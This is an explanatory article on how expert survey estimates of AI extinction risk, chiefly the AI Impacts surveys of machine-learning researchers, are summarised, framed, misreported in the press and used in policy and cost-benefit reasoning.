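# How expert survey estimates of AI risk are used in policy and investment decisions

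## What expert estimates of AI risk are and how decisions use them

Expert estimates of AI risk are judgements by AI researchers, forecasters or security officials about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or another catastrophe. They come from questionnaires, forecasting panels, interviews, social media posts and open letters. Legislators, AI companies, grant-makers and economists cite these estimates when deciding what to do about AI, often without saying what question the experts were answering.

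In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the median answer of the 1,321 respondents as 5%. In the same year as the survey, several hundred scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%, the news site Common Dreams reported.

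Writers often present survey results, individuals' estimates and public statements together as though they measured the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, puts a survey mean of 14.4% at the top of a list of twelve individuals' estimates, which range from 0% to 99.9%, and opens its conclusion with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios news article, prints a chart of survey results near the personal estimates of Elon Musk and others. The chart covers catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, with 21.5% for the highest category, while Musk's 20% is for doom at no particular date.

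### Surveys, statements and personal estimates

In an expert survey, organisers send a questionnaire to people chosen for their knowledge of a field and summarise the answers as a group. Its main advantage is that readers can find out how many people received it, how many replied and how widely their answers varied. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%.

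A risk statement is a signed public text saying that a risk is serious, usually without giving a probability. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote that its one-sentence statement should make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and should create common knowledge of how many experts share that concern. The statement was not meant to show agreement on a number. Dan Hendrycks and Dario Amodei both signed, although Grey and Segerie list Hendrycks's estimate as above 80% and Amodei's as 10–25%. Somebody who put the risk at 0.1% could have signed too. The share of readers who signed is also unknown, because nobody knows how many people read the statement and decided against signing.

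P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe catastrophe. The outcome, time span and assumptions vary by speaker. For example, some people assume that somebody will build superhuman AI, while others include the chance that nobody does. One person can also hold two figures. In June 2024 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% after allowing for the views of others. If a list shows only the lower range, readers can't tell that it already reflects other people's opinions, and counting it as a separate estimate alongside theirs counts some of those opinions twice.

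### What the probability of an unprecedented event means

An insurer who estimates a driver's chance of an accident next year at 5% bases the figure on records of many similar drivers, and can use next year's claims to check whether it was about right. No such record exists for extinction by AI. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to Hubinger's figure on the grounds that nobody has observed such an event and no field has a track record of predicting one.

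An expert can instead offer a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the modern form of this idea in the 1920s and 1930s by tying belief to bets. A person who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 10% should think ten cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so an urn makes a better comparison. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 10% considers it as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn with ten red balls and ninety white ones.

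An expert's estimates should be consistent with each other, and an outsider can check whether they are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated that, if AI progresses rapidly, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100, the figure was 15%. The estimates rise with time, and the estimate for AI is lower than the one for all causes, as they should be. But consistency is a weak test, because an expert who says 0.1% can pass it as easily as one who says 50%.

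Waiting to see whether extinction happens provides little evidence about which estimate was better. Suppose one expert puts the probability of extinction within ten years at 0.1% and another puts it at 50%. If humanity survives, that outcome had a probability of 99.9% under the first estimate and 50% under the second, so it favours the lower estimate by about two to one. A single toss that lands heads is equally good evidence that a coin has two heads. Survival would favour an estimate of 5% over one of 10% by only 0.95 to 0.90. If extinction occurred, nobody would be left to compare the estimates.

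Scribner writes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and quotes Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Grey and Segerie agree that there is no standard method, but still regard the estimates as important inputs for setting priorities. Experts can still show some of their reasoning. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, explained his figure of about 20% partly by a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or its users would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Critics can dispute these probabilities separately, although each is also a judgement.

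### How the summary changes the message

With a survey, somebody also has to turn many answers into one figure. Suppose that five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

The mean of the five answers, their sum divided by five, is 13.2%. That is higher than four of the answers because the 50% answer contributes 10 of the 13.2 percentage points. A reader who thinks each of the five answers is equally likely to be right still has good reason to use the mean.

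The median, or middle answer, is 5%. Making the highest or lowest answers more extreme does not change it. This protects it against a careless or attention-seeking respondent, but it also loses what a well-informed outlier knows.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.036, which converts back to a probability of about 3.5%. This method gives equal weight to equal ratios of odds. A move from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a move from 10% to 53%, because both multiply the odds by about ten. If all five experts learned the same new fact and doubled their odds, the combined odds would also double, which the ordinary mean does not guarantee.

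The threshold share is the percentage of respondents whose estimate is at or above a chosen threshold. Two of the five respondents gave at least 10%, so the share at that threshold is 40%. This measures how many people hold a view and does not mean the risk is 40%. The share also depends on the threshold. At 5% it would be 60%, and at 1% it would be 80%.

Changing one answer at a time brings out how differently the summaries behave:

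| Summary | Original five answers | Highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Share at or above 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

An answer of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other four answers were. Some real respondents do answer 0%, and others 100%, so anyone using this method on real data must first replace those answers with less extreme values, and the choice of replacement can strongly affect the result. Real data also show a gap between the mean and the median, which were 16.2% and 5% in the 2023 survey.

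A journalist could therefore accurately report the five invented answers by writing that experts put the risk at 13%, that the typical expert puts it at 5%, that two in five see at least a 10% chance, or that most think it is 5% or lower.

### Framing, non-response and calibration

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question rather than its content. In practice, wording and content often change together. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The result is a range because AI Impacts used several versions of the question, which did not all describe quite the same event.

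Organisers can also make mistakes when they write up the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would later say that the world resembled a given AI scenario, then reported the result as the probability of that scenario. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the panel, pointed this out. The institute then restored the question's wording, reporting that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose the "rapid" scenario.

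Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who do not. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report asking four groups in 2012 and 2013 to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point and to estimate its effects. Among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% replied, and their mean probability of an existential catastrophe was 24%. Among members of the Greek AI association, 10% replied, and their mean was 6%. The conference group made up a fifth of the people invited but supplied 72 of the 170 answers. The groups had different backgrounds, so the figures do not isolate the effect of non-response, but they show how much a pooled average depends on who replies.

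Self-selection can have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% from an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of the 2023 question. Other possible reasons the paper gives for the gap from the 2023 result include the added word "unimpeded", the use of answer ranges instead of a free numerical response, and more than two years of progress in AI.

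Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 of them will occur. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and some fields formally test experts on questions with known answers before relying on them. Near-term questions can provide such a record for AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, a forecast that can be scored in a few years. No one knows whether skill at such questions carries over to forecasting extinction.

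Forecasters can agree with each other without being well calibrated. When Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models were probably repeating published human opinion, in which case their agreement adds very little to it. Human experts who read the same surveys and each other's interviews may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

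### Four uses of an estimate

How much this matters depends on what the estimate is used for. Putting an issue on the agenda requires the least precision. After Hubinger's post, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition to US senators on the petition website Care2, presented one researcher's "more than 10%" as the odds according to insiders in general. It also gave the date as 2030, where Hubinger had written of the next decade. This is sloppy, but a senator deciding whether to hold a hearing could reasonably make the same decision at 3% as at 10%, since a needless hearing does little harm. It is enough that people with relevant knowledge are sincerely worried and can give reasons, and a signed statement can establish their sincerity without any number.

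A source used to justify a measure in the official record should be easy to trace, quoted in its original wording, and about the harm the measure addresses. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of a state bill on powerful AI models, quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement in full and names prominent signatories, so readers can easily trace it. The statement matches the bill only loosely, because it is about extinction, while the bill was largely about weapons capable of mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. The statement also doesn't address whether the computing power used to train models was a good way to decide which ones the bill should cover, which industry opponents disputed.

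A calculation needs an actual probability, for a defined outcome and period, under stated conditions. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $100 billion loss. Its break-even probability is 10%, since 10% × one tenth × $100 billion is $1 billion, and it pays for itself only if the loss is at least that likely. Of the summaries of the five invented answers, the mean of 13.2% is above this threshold, while the median and the geometric mean of odds are below it. The 40% share cannot be used in the formula. If the loss were $1 trillion, the break-even probability would fall to 1%, and the measure would pay for itself under any of the other three summaries. Conditions can matter just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 10% for a catastrophe by 2100 assumes rapid AI progress; with slow progress, the same experts' median was 2%. The calculation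 also depends on how much the measure reduces the risk, and a survey of extinction risk contains no information about that.

Triggering a rule when an estimate passes a threshold is the most demanding use, because a small difference in the number can determine whether a large consequence follows. The people who write the rule have to fix the question, the panel and the method of summary in advance, and they have to expect that anyone with money at stake will try to influence who sits on the panel. The five invented answers would trigger a rule set at 10% if it used their mean, but not if it used their median. If the expert who answered 50% failed to return the questionnaire, the mean would fall to 4%, below the threshold.

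## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers

The 5% and 14.4% that writers quote as AI researchers' estimate of the risk of extinction both come from the same questionnaire, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads from Berkeley, California, has run the survey four times since 2016. The questions have stayed almost the same, so the series gives some idea of how opinion has changed.

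### Who answered

The 2016 survey went to researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 352 answered. In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at the same conferences in 2021, and 738 answered. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, that 8–9% of recipients replied to the first emails in 2022 and that repeated reminders raised the response rate to about 17%.

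*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the much larger 2023 round, which AI Impacts ran with researchers at the universities of Bonn and Oxford. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, or in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

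Before the main mailing, the team tested whether offering payment would raise the response rate. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two pilot groups of 1,003 randomly chosen researchers, one offered payment and one not. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50, or an equivalent charitable donation, for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to the effective altruism movement, funded the work. The preprint came out in January 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025, in the journal that had published the 2016 results.

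AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a later survey, from 2024, and sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents to the previous year's survey.

Researchers' opinions may have changed a good deal since 2023. When AI Impacts asked them that year what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differed, so the gap doesn't measure a trend, but it is a reason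 not to present the 2023 answers as current opinion.

### The extinction questions

Nearly every respondent in 2023 answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one, they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

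For the other question, the software randomly assigned each person one of three wordings, called the general, control and 100-year questions below. All three ask for a single probability. AI Impacts did not use the 100-year question in 2022.

| Question | Key words | Time span | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | "in the long run" | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% |
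| General | "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the same outcome | None | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| 100-year | The general question, plus "within the next 100 years" | 100 years | Not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

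The 10% for the control question is odd because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. The people who got the narrower question still gave the higher median in both years. Each person saw only one wording, so no individual was inconsistent, but random groups this large should not have differed in that direction.

This pattern resembles the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a specific story to be more likely than the broader event that includes it, because details make the event easier to imagine. Another explanation that fits the results is that some respondents read the question as conditional, and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI.

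The rise in the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the effect, however. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until it jumps to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 19.4%. Given how widely the answers varied, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys, so the wording probably raised the estimates, though by much less than a factor of two.

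Adding "within the next 100 years" made even less difference. The mean was 1.8 points lower than for the general question, which could be chance, and the median did not change. Perhaps most respondents think nearly all of the risk falls within a century, or already had roughly that period in mind for the general question.

The answer format seems to have mattered more than any of these words. The mean for "extremely bad" in the overall-impact question was 9%, far below the general question's mean of 16.2%, although the same people answered both sets of questions. One would expect the overall-impact figure to be higher, because that question assumes that high-level machine intelligence arrives, while the general question allows that it may never arrive. But people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes tend to put something on each, which leaves less for the worst. Some respondents may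 also think that humanity could lose its power for good without the result being extremely bad.

A politician who wants to know whether researchers became more worried between 2022 and 2023 could get either answer from this table. On the overall-impact question, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the general and control questions barely changed. The median for "extremely bad" has been 5% since 2016, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also notes. The same post mentions a median of 2% for a similar question in a separate survey, which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues carried out in 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

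None of these questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because it was interested in any event that effectively ends humanity's prospects, even if people survive. Grace lists the combined wording among the survey's weaknesses. Some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. If so, the claim that "researchers see a 5% risk of extinction" overstates their estimate of that risk.

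Some critics suspect that people who write 5% mean something much smaller, because few people are used to expressing very small probabilities. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they first saw examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that somebody who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also wrote 10% or 50%, which would be strange ways to express tiny probabilities. Grace adds that she knows of only one study with this effect. This is a fair answer to the idea that the 5% is a rounding error, but it doesn't show that respondents would keep that estimate after comparing it with other rare events, which nobody asked them to do.

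### How the wording moves the forecast dates

The survey also asks when machines will match people, and framing affects these answers much more. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average all the curves, and report the year in which the average crosses 50%. This headline date need not match any respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

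Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (fixed probabilities). The others estimated the probability that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). Both formats measure the same curve, but in 2023 the fixed-probabilities group reached 50% after 17 years, or about 2040, and the fixed-years group after 34 years, or about 2057. AI Impacts gives the two groups equal weight and reports 2047. The fixed-years group also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, and AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate.

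A second pair of questions produces an even wider gap. Some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when full automation of labour would arrive, defined as when "all occupations are fully automatable". In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey (2060 and 2164) and over 70 in the 2016 survey. These answers are inconsistent because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

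Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two sets of questions got different answers. The questions differ in more than the definition. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought machines would take over last, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

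For a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare, the choice between these questions matters more than almost anything else in the survey, because one gives a date within the careers of officials now in their thirties and the other gives a date after their deaths. The change from 2022 to 2023 is better supported than either date. Both forecasts moved earlier, by 13 and 48 years, and even the fixed-years group, which gave later dates, expected high-level machine intelligence sooner in 2023 than the combined sample had in 2022.

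Grace and colleagues treat these framing effects as evidence that their respondents' forecasts are inaccurate, and say that, as far as they know, AI researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting. Superforecasters have given much lower probabilities of extinction. The survey is better evidence of researchers' stated views than of what will happen.

### What a 15% response rate allows

The survey is incomplete evidence even of researchers' opinions, because 85% of the people with working addresses did not reply. Roughly half of the 15% who replied put the risk at 5% or more, or about 7.5% of everyone invited. From the answers alone, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 7.5%, if every non-respondent would have given a lower figure, to about 92.5%, if every non-respondent would have said 5% or more.

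Inviting more people would not narrow this range. If 15% reply and half of them are concerned, the bounds are 7.5% and 92.5% however many people are invited. AI Impacts is right that its survey is large, but a larger sample reduces only the random sampling error, which is already only about two percentage points for a share of 50% with 2,778 respondents.

Both extremes are far-fetched, and it's more useful to ask how much response rates would have to differ between concerned researchers and the rest. For the true share of concerned researchers to be a third instead of a half, they would have to reply at twice the rate of the others, 22.5% against about 11%. That could happen in a voluntary survey without anyone noticing. For the true share to be 10%, they would have to reply at nine times the rate, 75% against about 8%. A difference that large would need a cause, such as an invitation that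 advertised the topic.

The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, although it named some of the authors and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds. In 2022, AI Impacts tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. It found no systematic effect on the response rate, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment.

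Respondents also rarely dropped out. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that the median answer to the extinction question would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped it were among the least worried. Another 15% or so of the people who looked at the questions left before answering any. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

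The team looked up public information on a random sample of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to compare the two groups. Researchers in industry replied at 61% of the overall rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. A group's lower response rate distorts the result only if its opinions differ from those of other researchers. Industry and academic respondents both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Respondents who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, so their lower participation should pull the overall estimate down slightly. Women thought extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were less likely, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

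Seniority affects the answers a little more than AI Impacts suggests. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, as did 59% of those with 1,000 or more citations. But the figure fell to 54.4% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51.4% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty. A survey that reached more veterans might have found slightly less concern, but it would not have shown that the profession dismisses the risk.

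AI Impacts relies most on a different check. It looked only at respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning they had discussed the subject a few times at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so it is hard to see how activists could have produced the headline number. Only 10.3% of all respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal", so there were few activists to begin with.

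The check is much less informative about people who dismiss the idea of superhuman machines. Someone who regards such machines as science fiction has probably thought little about their social effects, and may delete the email or close the questionnaire for the same reason. These people would be missing from both the low-interest group and the full sample, so both medians would be too high. Comparing citations and employers can't detect this either, unless dismissing the topic is correlated with one of the traits that the team looked up.

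Asking people why they declined would be more direct. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link to its invitations where people could give their reasons. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting to draw attention to long-term risks. Grace also mentions that AI Impacts could pay some people far more than $50 and estimate the effect. If $500 brought in many researchers whom $50 did not, and their answers were similar to everyone else's, there would be much less doubt about non-response bias.

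One of the preprint's breakdowns appears to contain an error. In one appendix table, 71% of the people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In the next table, the median for people who had thought more is 5%. A group with a median of 5% can't have 71% of its members above 10%. The 5% median fits better with the full sample, in which 38% gave 10% or more.

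### The critics

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and under that assumption almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that people who answer such surveys analyze the risks carefully, and would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit.

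The objection about assumptions applies to the overall-impact question but not to the three extinction questions, which allow respondents to think that such machines will never exist. The answers to those three had higher means, so the assumption can't explain the alarming results. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction.

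Dietterich's other point is harder to answer, and Grace largely accepts it. She told Scientific American that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In the FAQ she describes the forecasts as rough estimates, and says that urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response to them than acting on the exact numbers. She defends the forecasts by arguing that every AI policy already rests on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She adds that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey showed that this was false, and whether the median is 2% or 10% hardly matters for that purpose.

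Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, such as what the AI could do or when. He also thinks such vague ideas draw attention away from urgent existing problems. Grace replied that the different concerns "add together as an emphasis to be careful". The 2023 respondents did not seem to feel they had to choose between them. Of those who rated a list of dangers over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said so of worsening inequality. The question about human inability to control AI comes closest to naming a mechanism, and it drew the highest estimates. Specifying a mechanism might therefore improve the question, but it probably would not lower the estimates.

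Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that recruiting people this way favours junior people and those keen to have their voices heard. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that their respondents had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it, than the people who did not reply. AI Impacts has the seniority figures to answer the criticism about junior people.

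Mitchell also objected to who was invited. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, partly to address earlier criticism that too few people had answered, but the six don't include the main conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts found that respondents from the original two venues held much the same views as the full sample, but that comparison doesn't show what specialists in AI ethics would have said. Legislators who cite the survey are relying on the views of people who build and study AI systems, few of whom study the effects of those systems on society professionally.

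Others object to the funding. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the effective altruism movement, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with letting the movement set the agenda for the industry and its regulation. Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which have both supported AI Impacts, promote the movement. Grace said that such criticism is probably hard to avoid, but that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary. In the FAQ, she adds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also went to respondents, and she writes that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias in order to introduce bias.

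This is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that someone biased the results, but it doesn't fully address Weiss-Blatt's concern about agenda-setting. A funder can influence what the public discusses by paying for a large survey on one subject and not on another, even if it doesn't affect the answers.

Émile Torres, a philosopher quoted in Breezy Scroll, objects that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record" of predicting the field's progress. Research from 2012 found that experts' long-range predictions about AI were no more accurate than the general public's.

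### "Half of AI researchers"

The survey's best-known claim in politics predates all this criticism. In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology, gave a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*. They said that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct from our inability to control AI. Later that month they repeated a version of the claim in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, introducing it with a reference to more than 700 researchers.

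The wording about control shows that the claim comes from the 2022 survey's control question. Of that year's 738 respondents, 162 answered it. Their median answer was 10%, so at least 81 people gave 10% or more. Anyone who heard "half of AI researchers", or read about a survey of over 700, would have imagined a much larger number.

The small sample is not the most serious problem with the claim. AI Impacts chose the 162 people at random from its respondents, so their answers should represent the whole group's to within about eight percentage points. In 2023, about four times as many people (661) answered the same question, and the result was similar, at 51.4%.

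The choice of question affected the claim more. The general question, with 149 answers in 2022, had a median of 5%, so at most half of that group gave a probability of 10% or more. On the overall-impact question, with 559 answers, 48% gave at least 10%. Harris and Raskin's figure was therefore the highest available, though not by much. They also described the outcome as human extinction, although the question included disempowerment, and attributed the view to AI researchers in general, although they knew only about those who had replied. An accurate version would say that in 2022 about half of 162 surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance that a failure to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power.

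AI Impacts has itself been careless with this threshold. The range of 37.8% to 51.4% in the preprint's abstract correctly counts everyone who gave at least 10%. The announcement that DailyAI reproduced changed this to "about a third to a half give over 10%", and a passage in the preprint also uses "greater than 10%". That wording cannot be right for the control question, because its median was exactly 10% and so no more than half of the answers can be higher. Many respondents answered exactly 10%, and excluding them could lower the share considerably.

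### The 2023 result in the press and in scholarship

Scientific American noted that when the preprint appeared, the headlines were variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Such headlines present the median estimate as an opinion the researchers share.

BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* went further and attributed a 5% chance of extinction to "over 1,500" researchers. That count seems to come from the 57.8% of 2,704 respondents, about 1,560 people, who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. BroBible reported this minimum as the estimate of everyone in the group, though some had answered 25% or more.

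Reporters mostly had to choose between two forecast dates. VentureBeat ran a headline about a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. That rounds down the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence and leaves out the 2116 date for occupations. Most readers worried about their jobs would probably have found the question about occupations more relevant.

Academic authors make similar mistakes. Grey and Segerie quote 14.4%, the mean for the 100-year question, but leave out the question's reference to disempowerment and the median of 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), itself a survey of AI experts, reports that when AI Impacts asked when AI would exceed human performance, "the median expert answered 2061, and 10% answered 2026". The year 2061 is where the averaged curve of the 2016 round crossed 50%. The 10% is a probability on such a curve,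 but the sentence reads as if one researcher in ten had named 2026.

TIME reported the result briefly and accurately, writing that a majority of respondents thought AI posed at least a 5% chance of "causing human extinction or similarly severe outcomes".

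## Surveys that asked other people or asked differently

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. About 3% wrote about existential risk. AI Impacts, by contrast, named human extinction in its questions and asked for a probability.

A politician can therefore say that AI researchers see a 5% chance of catastrophe, or that only 3% of them say it is their biggest worry. Both claims can be true, because the 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of people.

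### What worries researchers most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, an online repository of research papers, between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed survey invitations to 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveyed, and includes social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply it in other fields.

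The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of those invited, only 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed the answers of 4,260 people (4.3%). More than three quarters of these people worked at universities or research organisations. The survey was only in English, and 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

The open question drew 3,718 answers. The team sorted them by hand after software gave unhelpful results. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team later reduced these to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

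The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, but the team had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Combined, these four categories could reach 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true total is probably lower, because some answers may count in more than one category and not all of them are about catastrophe. For example, one answer under "alignment and control" is about people relying on AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves their interests.

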